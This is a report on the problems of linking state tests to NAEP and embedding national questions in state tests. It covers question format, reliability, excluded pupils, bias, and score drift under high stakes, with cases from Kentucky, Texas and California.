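Two tests can cover the same topics and still measure different things if one is multiple choice and the other requires written answers. Pupils who have never had to explain a solution in writing may leave such questions blank, even when they know the mathematics. Their low scores then partly reflect inexperience with the format, and readers of the linked scores can't distinguish this from a lack of knowledge. The problem is more obvious in tests of writing. Scores on multiple-choice questions about grammar and punctuation may correlate with the quality of pupils' essays, but few people would accept them as a measure of how well a child writes.

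The committee had some evidence that question format can affect results. Linn, Shepard and Hartka separated the multiple-choice questions from the short-answer questions in an early NAEP mathematics assessment of the states. According to the National Research Council, the two sets of scores differed enough to change how the states ranked, even though both came from a single assessment with one framework and the same organisers.

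In another case, Maryland pupils took both the state's own test, which gave them a few passages or scenarios and asked for long written answers, and a commercial multiple-choice test that covered more topics. Yen and Ferrara compared the results of 5th graders who had taken both, and the correlations indicated that the tests measured somewhat different aspects of achievement. They were checking the state's test and did not try to link the two.

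Written answers also need human markers. A machine scores multiple-choice answers cheaply and with almost no error, but the reliability of human marking depends on how specific the scoring guide is and how well the markers are trained and supervised. Several studies found that handwriting affected the marks. Even when two states use similar questions, one may give credit for the method and the other for the correct result. The National Research Council observed that scoring practices commonly varied between states.

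Moving a test from paper to computer had shown little effect on what it measured, but replacing hands-on tasks with computer simulations had made a large difference. It is hard to predict which changes in format will matter, as NAEP's own history shows.

In the mid-1980s NAEP's organisers made several changes to how they measured reading. The 1986 results then showed large losses among 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Researchers investigated this "NAEP reading anomaly" in a series of studies published by Beaton and Zwick in 1990. They found several very small effects that could not have caused the drop individually but together had changed the results substantially.

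The anomaly shows the risk of checking differences one at a time when linking tests. A state test and NAEP may differ slightly in timing, question order and instructions, and a reviewer could reasonably dismiss each difference as too small to matter. NAEP's organisers had far more control over their own survey than anyone has over two tests from different publishers, yet they unintentionally produced an apparent fall in reading.

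### Measurement error

Forms that differ in reliability break the indifference rule of equating, because a weak pupil should prefer the less reliable one. Suppose, for example, that the pass mark is 60 on both forms and a pupil would average 50 if she could take either form many times. Chance errors have an SD of 5 points on the reliable form and 10 points on the unreliable one. She needs 10 points of luck to pass, which is two SDs on the reliable form and one SD on the other, so her chance of passing is about 2 per cent on the reliable form and about 16 per cent on the unreliable one. A classmate who would average 70 should choose the reliable form, because he has about a 2 per cent chance of failing it and about a 16 per cent chance of failing the other.

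The National Research Council explained that specialists tell this story to draw attention to the more likely situation, in which pupils must take the form they are given, which may be the less reliable one. If one state uses a short, unreliable test and another a long, reliable one, weak pupils have better odds of passing in the first state and strong pupils have worse odds, even if the scores are converted perfectly.

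Unreliability also makes it harder to find out how similar two tests are, because chance errors lower the correlation between them. The committee recommended calculating what the correlation would be without those errors:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the observed correlation between tests A and B, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are their reliabilities. Virginia's two mathematics tests had an observed correlation of .81. If both had a reliability of .90 (an assumed figure), the corrected correlation would also be .90, and the tests would rank pupils somewhat differently even if the scores contained no random noise. If both reliabilities were only .81, the corrected correlation would be 1, and all the disagreement would be noise. The distinction matters because adding questions to a test reduces noise but does not remove differences in what the tests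 measure. In Behuniak and Tucker's Connecticut study, which came close to the second case, the two tests correlated as highly as their reliabilities allowed.

### Who takes the test

States differed on whether pupils with disabilities or limited English had to take the test, and on what help they could have. The committee distinguished accommodations from modifications. An accommodation changes how a pupil takes the test without changing what it measures, for example a large-print or Braille version, a different schedule, or a scribe who fills in the answers. A modification changes what the test measures. For example, reading a reading test aloud to a pupil makes it a test of understanding speech.

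If only one of two tests allows accommodations, a link between them partly compares two different populations. Even a small difference between the populations can matter when the link matches score distributions. Suppose every pupil in a state takes the state's test, but NAEP leaves out the weakest 5 per cent. The remaining pupils average about 0.11 SD higher than the whole group, or roughly 4 points on the NAEP scale, so the link would give an average pupil on the state test a NAEP score that much too high. That is more than twice the error of 0.05 SD that the committee had suggested as a target for comparing districts. Real exclusions would distort the link less, because states and NAEP did not simply exclude the lowest scorers.

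The committee advised anyone linking two states' tests to ask how many pupils with disabilities or limited English take each one, what help they are allowed, and whose scores each state includes in its results.

### A bias that does not shrink

In its interim report, the National Research Council distinguished the accuracy of a link from its consistency. Accuracy resembles the margin of error in an opinion poll and improves as more pupils take part in the study. Consistency means that the link is the same in every group to which people will apply it. An inconsistent link is biased in favor of some pupils and against others. The committee counted next year's pupils among these groups, although nobody has data on them when the link is built.

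An example with two invented states, North and South, shows why a larger sample does not reduce bias. In North, teachers concentrate on the topics in test A, and a pupil who would score 250 on test B typically scores 60 on test A. In South, the curriculum doesn't favour test A, and a pupil who would score 250 on test B typically scores 56 on test A. A researcher uses data from North to build a link that converts 60 on test A to 250 on test B, with each point on test A worth 3.5 points on test B. When the researcher applies this link in South, it converts 56 to 236. Pupils in South therefore get linked scores that are 14 points too low on average, however many pupils in North the researcher tests.

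Individual predictions also have a random error, with an SD of 20 points in this example. If $b$ is the shared bias, $\sigma$ the SD of the random errors and $n$ the number of pupils in the average, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

| Pupils in South | Random error in the average | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 14 points | 24.4 points |
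| 25 | 4 points | 14 points | 14.6 points |
| 2,500 | 0.4 points | 14 points | 14.0 points |

The bias is hard to notice in a single pupil's score because the random error is larger, but it makes up nearly all of the error in the average for 2,500 pupils. A researcher who considers only the random error will therefore report South's average with a margin of less than one point either way, even though that average is wrong by 14 points.

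Including pupils from South when building the link would only spread the error across both states. If half of the sample came from each state, the link would put pupils in North about 7 points too high and those in South about 7 points too low. Separate links for the two states would remove the bias, but a pupil's linked score would then depend on the pupil's state as well as the pupil's answers. That is acceptable for estimating a state's average, but it would be hard to explain to two families whose children had the same score on the same test and received different linked scores.

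### The extra obstacles at NAEP

All these problems can arise between any two tests, but linking to NAEP raised others. NAEP does not produce individual scores, so researchers who wanted to link pupils' results to it had to improvise scores by giving pupils a few blocks of questions and marking them by NAEP's methods.

NAEP's content also differed by design from that of most state tests. Its frameworks came out of long consultation and reflected a broad national consensus on what schools should teach, rather than any one state's curriculum. A state that matched its test closely to its own curriculum, as many people thought it should, would tend to make the test less like NAEP.

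NAEP's achievement levels made linking harder still because they depend on the test's mix of question types. About half of NAEP's questions were multiple choice and half required a written answer. The National Research Council, citing work by Linn and colleagues, reported that in one subject in the 1990 state assessment, 78 per cent of pupils would have reached at least the basic level on their multiple-choice answers, but only 3 per cent on their longer written answers. The differences in other NAEP assessments were smaller but still substantial. If reaching "basic" depends this much on the type of question, a multiple-choice state test cannot easily replace the mix on which NAEP's board set its levels.

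Each level also came with a paragraph describing what pupils at that level know and can do. If a link placed a child at the proficient level, the child would receive a description of skills that the state's test might never have covered. NAEP had never placed individual pupils in its levels, so nobody had publicly compared the descriptions with individual pupils' answers. The committee thought a detailed linking study would be a good opportunity to do this, but it knew of no plans for one. It took no position on the existing dispute about how the board had set the levels.

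When a test is only modestly related to NAEP, the best link for estimating a state's results differs from the best link for predicting one pupil's score, and the two links put different percentages of pupils at each level. If a state used both, its official estimate of the number of proficient pupils could differ from the number whose parents got letters saying their child was proficient.

The designers of the planned national tests could follow NAEP's specifications. Even so, *Linking Proposed National Tests To NAEP Bedevils Researchers* (Lawton and Diegmueller, 1998) reported that subcontractors on the project were having trouble making sure that scores could be connected to NAEP. One visible difference from NAEP was that 80 per cent of the planned questions were multiple-choice. A longer version of NAEP might still have made a link possible, but the few attempts at this had produced limited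 and mixed results.

### How to judge a link

The committee set out a procedure for building a link and checking whether it was good enough. Before any pupil takes a test, the builders should state the link's purpose: whether it will compare individuals or groups, how long it will be in use, and whether people will use it to compare boys with girls or one ethnic group with another. They should then set a target for accuracy that fits this purpose.

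The next step is to decide which groups the link must stay the same across. For comparing states, the main concern is differences in curriculum. Individual pupils differ in preparation, motivation, background and many other ways, any of which can affect one test more than the other. The National Research Council held that a link for individual scores must be stable across all these differences, which is a large part of why the committee was so doubtful about such links.

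The builders then need data, preferably from a sample of pupils who take both tests. Testing conditions should be as similar as possible, including the time of year, the breaks and anything that affects how hard pupils try. The builders should use the accuracy target to work out beforehand how many pupils they need from each group they want to examine separately. If two groups each take one of the tests along with a shared anchor test, the builders cannot calculate the correlation between the two tests they want to link, because nobody has taken both.

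From the data, the builders estimate each test's reliability and the correlation between the tests, and check whether the relationship is linear. If it is and the two sets of scores have similar distributions, a linear link is suitable. Otherwise the committee preferred to match percentiles. The builders estimate the link's error, then rebuild the link for each group separately. The differences between the groups' links, averaged over the range of scores, show how much a pupil's result would depend on which group was used to build the link.

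Finally, the builders should collect new data later and retest the link. Links that looked good at first had often failed within a short time, partly because teachers and pupils respond to the stakes of a test. The committee cautioned that a link can contain hidden errors even when the two tests look alike to subject experts and pass a careful statistical evaluation, so it treated the checks across groups and over time as essential. Those checks can also miss problems. In the link between the military entrance test and NAEP, comparing groups did not reveal the applicants' probable lack of effort, which the requirement for equal conditions would have exposed.

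### Whether the standard was too strict

One can object that this procedure holds a link to a stricter standard than anyone applies to a test. Ordinary tests also misclassify pupils near a pass mark and favour children whose teachers happened to cover the right topics, and schools use them anyway. The National Research Council committee acknowledged this in a single remark, noting that people judging a link "would not necessarily wish to adopt standards" stricter than those for the tests themselves. It did not say how far this should soften its conclusions.

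In a footnote elsewhere, the committee suggested that a fairer way to judge the error in linked scores is to compare the uncertainty after linking with the uncertainty before. It thought that McLaughlin's data did not permit a proper comparison, but the Virginia correlation, which gave a 95 per cent interval of about 1.15 SD either way, permits a rough one. A prediction from another form of the same test would have an interval of 0.85 SD either way if the test's reliability were .90, and 0.61 SD if it were .95. Changing to a different test therefore widens the interval by about a third if the reliability is .90 and nearly doubles it if the reliability is .95. A good deal of the uncertainty in a linked score comes from the tests themselves rather than the link.

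So the objection has some force for random error. Rejecting a link for missing the committee's example target of 95 per cent correct classification would be unreasonable, because two forms of the same test would probably miss it too. The objection is weaker for bias. A single test may favour one curriculum, but all the pupils who take it answer the same questions, and anybody can read those questions and see what they favour. A linked score also depends on a formula that researchers built from other pupils' results, possibly in another state, and a parent cannot see whom the formula favours. The committee accepted that the tests themselves caused some of this unfairness, but held that linking magnified it.

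The committee also left policy makers and educators to decide how much error was tolerable, and said that responsible people could disagree about it. Its verdict of "not feasible" therefore depended partly on how the linked scores would be used. The committee had assumed that Congress wanted a substitute for the national tests, with a meaningful score for every child, and most of the evidence suggested that linking could not provide one. A state that only wanted to estimate its own average could accept the same evidence and reasonably decide to link its test anyway.

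## Stakes, and why links go out of date

A link that is accurate enough for a state's average in its first year may not stay accurate. Both committees warned that a test's stakes, meaning the consequences of its results for pupils, teachers or schools, can change how it relates to another test after researchers have linked the two. High stakes were already common on state tests. In a 1996 survey that the National Research Council tabulated, 17 states used a test in deciding who could graduate from high school, and eight used results to give schools awards or recognition. NAEP had almost no stakes, because its designers had built in safeguards to keep it a neutral monitor of progress.

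### A link made at the start

When state test results matter, teachers spend more time on what the test covers, districts bring their curriculum closer to it, and pupils have more reason to try. Few teachers have such a reason to prepare pupils for NAEP. The National Research Council described the state test as becoming, in effect, easier for each new group of pupils, while NAEP stays as difficult as before. If researchers build a link when the state introduces its rewards or sanctions, a few years later it will predict NAEP scores that are too high.

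An invented example shows the size of the problem. Test A has an average of 50 and an SD of 10, and NAEP has an average of 270 and an SD of 35. In the first year, researchers build a linear link that converts 50 to 270, with each point on test A worth 3.5 points on NAEP. The state then begins to reward schools for high scores. Four years later its average has risen by 0.4 SD on test A but by only 0.1 SD on NAEP. If scores follow a bell curve and NAEP's proficient level begins at 294, the old link gives these results:

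| | First year | Four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Average on test A | 50 | 54 |
| NAEP average predicted by the link | 270 | 284 |
| Actual NAEP average | 270 | 273.5 |
| Predicted share at or above proficient | 25% | 39% |
| Actual share at or above proficient | 25% | 28% |

The link is wrong by 10.5 points, or 0.3 SD, the difference between the two gains. Projection would reduce the error only to 0.22 SD, because with a correlation of .81 between the tests it would predict a NAEP gain of 0.32 SD instead of 0.4. If a neighbouring state attaches no consequences to its own test, its link may stay accurate, and the first state will wrongly appear to have moved 0.3 SD ahead.

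No check in the first year can reveal this error, because its cause has not happened yet. Linn and Kiplinger found drift of up to 0.15 SD in two years. The first committee concluded that anyone who linked a high-stakes test to a low-stakes one would have to rebuild the link regularly. Each new link needs fresh NAEP results, which the link was meant to make unnecessary, so rebuilding it removes much of the benefit.

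### Effort, learning and inflation

Stakes can fall on schools or on pupils, and the two respond in ways that affect a link differently. The chapter on accountability in *Educational Measurement* (2026) distinguishes systems in which officials hold schools to account from those in which schools and teachers hold pupils to account. Pupils who must pass a test to graduate have a reason to try hard on the day, whereas a school that wants a bonus has a reason to change its teaching months earlier.

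Equal scores on the same test can mean different things if some pupils try harder than others. The National Academies' *Environment for Embedding*, a chapter of the second committee's report, gives the example of two states that administer an identical test in the same way. One requires it for graduation, and the other does not tell parents the results. Pupils in the second state may hardly try, so a given score there may reflect more knowledge than the same score in the first. Kiplinger and Linn (1993), in *Raising the Stakes of Test Administration*, noted that critics accused NAEP of underestimating achievement for this reason, and low effort probably spoiled the link between NAEP and the military entrance test. Low effort is less of a problem for trends. If pupils try equally little on NAEP every time, a link built under those conditions already allows for it. The link fails when effort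 changes, for example when a state turns a test with no consequences into a graduation requirement. Such a change probably raises scores once rather than year after year.

Scores may also rise because pupils learn more. The second committee thought higher scores entirely appropriate if teachers and pupils worked harder on the subject the test represents. If pupils improve across the whole subject, their NAEP scores should rise too and the link may survive, but if they improve only on the topics in the state's curriculum, NAEP scores will reflect only part of the gain.

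*Score inflation* is a gain on one test that does not carry over to other tests of the same subject. If a pupil knows 10 of the 20 words on a vocabulary test, a teacher who finds out which words are on it can drill the other 10, and the pupil then gets full marks after learning only 10 new words. Teachers usually take less crude shortcuts, such as having pupils practise the exact types of question the state often sets.

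In the invented example, any mix of effort, narrow learning and inflation could account for the 0.3 SD that did not appear on NAEP. How much the state's pupils have gained depends on the mix, but the link is equally wrong in every case.

Some writers dispute that stakes cause score inflation at all. The essay *Source of Lake Wobegon* blames lax security and cheating by educators. It calls the evidence against high stakes "less than abundant" and largely dependent on one quasi-experiment in an unidentified school district. The cause makes little difference to a link, because leaked questions also raise scores on the state test without raising them on NAEP. But it does affect the remedy, since a state that accepted the essay's view would tighten test security and keep the stakes as they are.

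### Kentucky and North Carolina

Kentucky introduced a new state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), as part of a general reform of its schools. In October 1994 Education Week reported a steep one-year rise in the state's index, which averaged results in five subjects. The index rose from 26.4 to 33.2 points in grade 4, from 27.6 to 33.7 in grade 8, and from 27.9 to 38.4 in grade 12. Robert Sexton, who led a citizens' group that monitored the reform, found the results encouraging but said "we have to be real cautious and look at the long run".

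In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) asked Kentucky teachers how their schools had prepared for the test. Teachers described both broad changes in their lessons and practice aimed at the test. They credited the early gains much more to practice and familiarity with the test than to any improvement in knowledge or skills. Teachers are not neutral, but their bias would probably be towards crediting their own teaching, so this answer deserves some weight.

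Koretz and Barron then evaluated how much of Kentucky's large score gains reflected real learning rather than inflation, in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998). The first committee cited work by Koretz on Kentucky and by Williams and colleagues on North Carolina for examples of links that looked good at first but soon failed. It said scores in both states had improved "somewhat more" on the state's test than on NAEP, but gave no figures. North Carolina is the more informative case for linking because its link, when new, had predicted the state's average with only modest error.

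Comparisons of this kind assume that NAEP measures the same population each time, but this was not quite true in Kentucky. The state's average in 4th-grade reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Lauress Wise pointed out that the share of pupils whom NAEP excluded grew from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent over the same period. If the excluded pupils had all been the state's weakest readers, the added exclusions alone would have raised the average by about 3 points, or half of the apparent gain. That is an upper limit, but the real gap between the state's trend and NAEP's could have been wider than it looked.

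### Texas

Better figures exist for Texas, where pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate and teachers and principals were evaluated partly on the results. Scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people called it the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on TAAS and NAEP, in SD units, to check whether other tests showed similar gains.

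Between 1994 and 1998, white pupils gained 0.13 SD in 4th-grade reading on NAEP and pupils of colour gained 0.15. On TAAS, white pupils gained 0.31 SD over the same years, and black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49. If someone had linked the two tests in 1994 by matching distributions, NAEP scores estimated from TAAS in 1998 would have been about 0.18 SD too high for white pupils and up to 0.34 SD too high for the others. The link would also have misrepresented the gap between groups. White pupils averaged 1 SD above black pupils on NAEP in 1998, slightly more than in 1994, while the gap on TAAS was about half that size and shrinking.

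Texas had made some real progress in 4th-grade mathematics. Its NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 SD between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, but its TAAS scores rose even more over a similar period. In 8th-grade mathematics, its NAEP gains were close to the national ones.

Klein and colleagues also had results from about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. These pupils took TAAS in spring 1997. A few weeks later, they took a multiple-choice science test, a mathematics test with written answers and a test of practical science.

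| Correlation between | Individual pupils | School averages |
|---|---|---|
| Written mathematics and multiple-choice science | .55 | .78 |
| TAAS mathematics and written mathematics | .46 | .02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | .81 | .85 |

Correlations between tests normally rise when researchers average scores by school, because chance errors cancel. Here, the correlation between the state's mathematics test and the other test disappeared. A link between them would have been almost useless for identifying which schools were better at mathematics. Uneven preparation could produce this pattern, since all the pupils in a school share its effects.

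The sample had only 20 schools, though, so a correlation near zero has a margin of roughly .44 either way. That is consistent with a moderate relationship, but not with one as strong as .78. The schools came from one part of Texas and did not represent the state, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them. They also did not claim to know why TAAS and NAEP disagreed, but they thought narrow preparation was a plausible explanation, because Texas published the questions after each test and the next year's looked very similar.

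Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* observed that the researchers had collected the 20-school sample for other purposes, and that their findings clashed with an earlier study from the same organisation, in which Grissmer and colleagues found that Texas tended to do better on NAEP than other states after allowing for differences in pupils' backgrounds. The two findings are compatible, because a state can do well on NAEP and still report gains on its own test several times larger than its NAEP gains. A link depends only on whether the two gains match.

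### Trends under the No Child Left Behind Act

Researchers studied Kentucky and Texas because their gains were so large, so these states may not be typical. The No Child Left Behind Act put schools in every state under pressure to raise scores, which made a wider comparison possible. Andrew Ho found that between 2003 and 2005, scores on state tests in 26 states rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations more than scores on NAEP. Jacob found a gap of the same size in four states in the 1990s.

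Both results appear in the most recent and most thorough comparison, *Two Watches* by reardon, Ho and Min (2026). They analysed reading and mathematics trends in grades 4 and 8 from 2009 to 2024, leaving out periods when a state changed its test or its pass marks. They checked the records of suspicious cases without knowing which showed large gaps and which were placebos, to avoid finding only the changes they expected. On average, state tests overstated NAEP trends by about 0.05 SD every two years.

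At that rate a link would be wrong by 0.1 SD, or 3 to 4 points on the NAEP scale, after four years, and by 0.25 SD after ten. The drift is much slower than in Texas, but the four-year error is already twice the standard error that the first committee had suggested as a target for comparing districts. Many links would not last ten years, because test scores often stop being comparable sooner. Only 64 per cent of the two-year trends that the researchers looked for had comparable scores at both ends, and only 17 per cent did from 2013 to 2015, when many states adopted new tests.

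States that improved more on their own tests generally improved more on NAEP too, which would be hard to explain if inflation caused nearly all the gains. After allowing for chance error, reardon and his colleagues put the correlation between state and NAEP trends at 0.74 to 0.83. NAEP trends are also noisy, with an estimated reliability of only 0.45, so a gap between one state's trend and its NAEP trend over two years may be chance. In some cases an estimate based on state results came closer to the true NAEP trend than NAEP's own measured trend did. Researchers can therefore correct for the average drift, but the correction will be too small for a state where scores inflate as fast as they may have in Texas.

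### Alignment or inflation

Defenders of state tests can reply that scores on those tests ought to rise faster than NAEP scores. A state writes a curriculum, builds a test to match it and holds schools responsible for the results so that teachers will teach that curriculum. If teachers do, pupils will improve most on what the state asked them to learn. NAEP is based on a national consensus that no state has to follow, so it will not measure some of that improvement.

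Iowa provides good evidence that a difference in test content alone can make two trends diverge. Its schools used the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills voluntarily, so the stakes were comparatively low. The publisher added a computation test in 1978 but left it out of the total mathematics score. The National Academies reported that 8th graders' total scores rose until the early 1990s and then held steady. With computation included, the same pupils' scores peaked in 1991 and then fell steadily.

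Accountability may also have produced learning that NAEP can detect. The *Standards Assessments Accountability White Paper* reports that schools under pressure adopted curricula that matched state standards and spent far more time on reading and mathematics, and that some researchers found larger NAEP gains in states with stronger accountability policies. It also reports extensive test preparation, so both explanations, learning and test preparation, can be true of the same state.

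Several kinds of evidence could distinguish alignment from score inflation. The most direct is a further test that covers the state's own curriculum but uses unfamiliar questions and has no consequences. Only pupils who have learned the curriculum, rather than just the state's test, will do better on it. Klein and colleagues recommended regular checks with outside tests, which they called audit testing. Researchers could also divide NAEP's questions by topic. A state's NAEP scores should rise only on the topics its curriculum stresses if alignment explains the gap, but stay flat on all topics if the state's own scores are inflated. Changing the state's test would also provide evidence, because gains that came from familiarity with the old questions should vanish.

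The Texas study does not settle the matter, because Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of TAAS and NAEP in detail. They did ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas than in the rest of the country. That is a fair question about 4th-grade reading, where gains on TAAS were at least twice those on NAEP, but asking it does not measure how much the content of the two tests differed.

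Both explanations lead to the same error for anyone using a link. The difference matters to the state, which can keep trusting its own scores if alignment explains the gap but not if inflation does. An outside test can help show which explanation is right only while nobody has a reason to prepare for it. The National Research Council mentioned a concern that linking would bring NAEP closer to local tests and make it less independent. If linked scores carried rewards, teachers would have a reason to coach for NAEP too.

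### California's choice of tests

High stakes can make a link between tests unreliable even before teaching changes, if schools can choose which test to take. California's abandoned 1996 plan would have let districts choose among linked tests. The state would have rated each school on its pupils' results, and schools with high scores could have earned money.

Many people feared that districts would choose whichever test came closest to what they already taught. Suppose the links' errors average zero across the state's districts and have an SD of 0.1 for any one district. If the state assigns the tests, a district is as likely to lose as to gain. If the district can pick the most favourable of five tests, it gains 0.12 SD on average. With 40 tests to choose from, it gains 0.22 SD, or nearly 8 points on NAEP. Real districts could not have known the errors exactly, but they could have compared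 each test with their textbooks.

More accurate links would have reduced the advantage of choosing a favourable test without removing the incentive to look for one. This problem and the experts' doubts about the links helped to defeat the plan. California chose a single test instead, which ended the search for favourable tests, although schools could still teach to the chosen test.

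## The 1999 report on placing national questions inside state tests

Linking estimates how pupils would do on a test they have not taken. With *embedding*, a state includes some questions from a national test in its own test, and pupils' answers to those questions produce a second, national score. In October 1998, weeks after the first committee's final deadline, Congress asked the National Research Council whether embedding would work.

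### A second compromise

The dispute over national tests was still unsettled. Clinton signed a spending bill that month, Public Law 105-277, which let NAEP's governing board keep writing questions but not try them out on pupils. Hoff (1998) reported in *National Tests, Albeit Weaker, Survive Attack* that both sides declared victory. The compromise also ordered a study of whether states could add a block of NAEP questions to their own tests instead of using separate national tests. A White House file from the Domestic Policy Council contains a draft ban on national testing, followed by "AND/OR" and draft wording for this study, which suggests that the negotiators saw the two as parts of one bargain.

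Embedding was attractive because it made the distinction between a state test and a national one less sharp. The president's education adviser, Michael Cohen, told Hoff that the administration would endorse it if the technical problems could be solved. Policy makers had accepted that existing tests were too diverse to link, but they still wanted comparable scores without another exam. The National Research Council's *Embedding Questions* (1999), the report that came out of the new study, lists the questions policy makers asked next, including whether a state could "sprinkle" a few items from one test into another and extract the results separately.

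Some states were already exploring this through Achieve, a non-profit group led by governors and business executives. It invited teams from at least 13 states to Washington in January 1998 to discuss how to make their test results comparable. Lawton (1998), in *States Set To Examine How To Make Testing Nationally Comparable*, reported that Achieve's president, Robert Schwartz, was considering three options, including a common pool of questions for states to embed in their tests. Colorado's governor, Roy Romer, proposed the meeting. His state had just published poor results on a demanding new test, and he wanted evidence that its standards were right. By October Achieve was working with 20 states.

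The National Research Council assigned the study to the Committee on Embedding Common Test Items in State and District Assessments. Daniel Koretz, who had investigated Kentucky's score gains, chaired it, and its nine members included people from a state testing office, a commercial publisher and the Iowa testing programme. Paul Holland, who had led the first committee, was the liaison. The committee finished in nine months. It accepted the earlier findings about linking, so it concentrated on whether embedded questions could provide comparable scores without a link.

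### A common test and a common measure

The committee called its goal a *common measure*, which means the same thing as the first study's common scale. A score has to support the same inference in every place and every year. A *common test* is just a test that everybody takes.

Pupils can have a common measure without taking a common test. Those who sit different forms of the SAT answer different questions, but equating puts their scores on one scale. A common test also does not always provide a common measure, for example when two states give an identical test but only one allows calculators.

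The committee judged embedding against the most expensive arrangement, in which every pupil takes two complete and separate tests, the state's own and a national one. Even this arrangement provides a common measure only if all states give the national test in the same way and use the scores for similar purposes. According to the National Academies, the states were far from doing so.

The time of year when pupils are tested affects their scores because they learn during the year. Using the 1998 NAEP results for 4th-grade reading, the committee assumed that pupils progress at the average rate for their grade. On that assumption, testing three months later could change a state's average by up to 16 points, the gap between Massachusetts in 5th place and Arkansas in 31st. That figure looks too high, since the same rate would add 48 points, well over one standard deviation, in a nine-month school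 year. But even a quarter of the effect, 4 points, would exceed the first committee's target for comparing districts.

States also differed in the help they allowed pupils with special needs. Forty states allowed extra time and 35 allowed someone to read the questions aloud, but only 7 allowed spell checkers. Some states published all their questions after each test and others published none. If one state gave the national test in October and another in April, teachers in the second state could find out what was on it.

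Suppose two states give the same mathematics test in the same way, and it stresses algebra. One state teaches algebra in 8th grade. The other teaches probability and data analysis that year and leaves algebra until 9th. A low score in the second state correctly shows that a pupil knows little algebra, but concluding that the pupil is weak in mathematics would be misleading. The committee held that whether such a comparison is fair depends on which of these inferences people draw.

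A pupil who takes two tests may get conflicting scores. The committee expected complaints from parents whose children did well on the national test but badly on a state test with serious consequences. It still thought that two good tests reveal more about a pupil than one, as long as people treat each score as partial evidence.

### What happens to a question when it moves

Embedding saves time by leaving out part of a test, but it usually changes the conditions under which pupils answer the rest. A *context effect* is a change in performance caused by a question's setting rather than by what pupils know. Pupils get tired, so a question becomes harder at the end of a long test, especially one with a lot of reading and writing. A question on Pythagoras' theorem may be easier among other questions on the theorem than on a test with no others. One question can also give away the answer to another.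 Test makers check for this, but somebody would have to check again after mixing questions from two tests.

Smaller details can matter too, such as the wording of the instructions, the page layout, the number of answer choices and whether "none of the above" is one of them. Questions that need a written answer are particularly sensitive to their place in the test, because many pupils skip them and their place affects how likely pupils are to do so.

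The committee drew on a large body of research into context effects but could not give a typical size, because the effects varied greatly between studies, sometimes for unknown reasons. This is a serious problem for embedding, since nobody can correct for an effect of unknown size. A state can reduce the risk by keeping blocks of questions intact, in the same position, in a test of the same length and difficulty, but the committee warned that even this might not eliminate the effects.

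Shortening a test also makes its scores less reliable. If the questions are similar to each other, the usual formula for the reliability of a shortened test (the Spearman–Brown formula) is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the reliability of the full test and $k$ is the fraction of the questions that remain. For an invented national test with 60 questions and a reliability of .90, it gives:

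| Questions embedded | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 60 | .90 |
| 30 | .82 |
| 15 | .69 |
| 5 | .43 |

With five questions, chance would account for more than half of the variation in scores. Adding a few national questions to a state test therefore can't give reliable scores for individual pupils, even if every question works exactly as it did in the original test.

A short extract may also represent the full test badly. This can affect whole states as well as individual pupils, since a few questions may match one state's curriculum better than another's.

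The committee examined three ways of embedding, which differ in how much of the national test pupils take and in who controls it:

| Arrangement | National questions each pupil answers | Who chooses them | Who sets the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete tests | All | The national test's makers | The national test's makers |
| Double duty | All | The national test's makers | The national test's makers |
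| NAEP blocks | Three blocks | NAEP's governing board | NAEP, as far as states can follow its rules |
| Item bank | Any number | Each state | Each state |

### National questions that count twice

The National Research Council's *Three Designs for Embedding* describes a "double-duty" scenario, which shortens the state's test and leaves the national one whole. State officials first decide what their own test should cover. They then pick the commercial national test that comes closest, identify which of its questions match the state's standards, and write new questions to cover the rest. Pupils take the complete national test under its publisher's rules and the state's extra questions at about the same time. The national score uses all the national questions, while the state score uses the extra questions and the national ones that match the state's standards.

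How much time this saves depends on how much the two tests overlap. Suppose a state wants a test of 60 questions and the national test has 50. If 30 of the national questions suit the state, pupils answer 80 questions in all instead of 110. If only 10 do, they answer 100.

More than 20 states already used this method, and the committee considered the national scores essentially as good as those from two separate tests. However, the scores are comparable only among states that choose the same national test, and the states had not all agreed on one. NAEP could not be that test because it does not produce individual scores. Pupils who need an accommodation that the national test does not offer would get only part of a state score.

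Counting some of the national questions towards a state score as well can also distort the national score over time. When the state score has serious consequences, teachers have a reason to coach pupils for those questions, and the coaching inflates the national score.

### NAEP blocks in state booklets

The second scenario is closer to what Congress had asked about. All pupils take three blocks of NAEP questions, in 8th-grade mathematics or 4th-grade reading, along with their state's test. States must keep the blocks intact and time them separately. Pupils answer them at the start of the state test or in a separate session shortly before or after it. The state schedules the test near the middle of NAEP's season, provides calculators where the questions require them, and follows NAEP's rules on which pupils to excuse. Each pupil receives the usual state score and a NAEP achievement level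 with a margin of error.

This controls many of the conditions but adds 45 to 75 minutes of testing in each subject. NAEP's designers never meant a block to represent the whole assessment, and even three blocks together are likely to be unbalanced. States would probably have to use blocks that NAEP had already published, because if secret blocks were widely used, teachers could teach to them and make NAEP's trends look better than they should.

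The scoring would also have to change. NAEP estimates results for groups by combining each pupil's few answers with information about the pupil's characteristics. The resulting figures, called plausible values, are not scores for individuals. An individual score would have to depend only on the pupil's answers, and scores calculated that way would be distributed differently from NAEP's published results. Pupils may also try harder on blocks given with a state test that matters to them than they do on NAEP, which would raise their scores.

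The National Research Council cited McLaughlin's 95 per cent interval of 70 points to show how imprecise the scores would be. With an interval that wide, about 70 per cent of pupils would be placed in the correct achievement level, about 14 per cent below it and 16 per cent above it.

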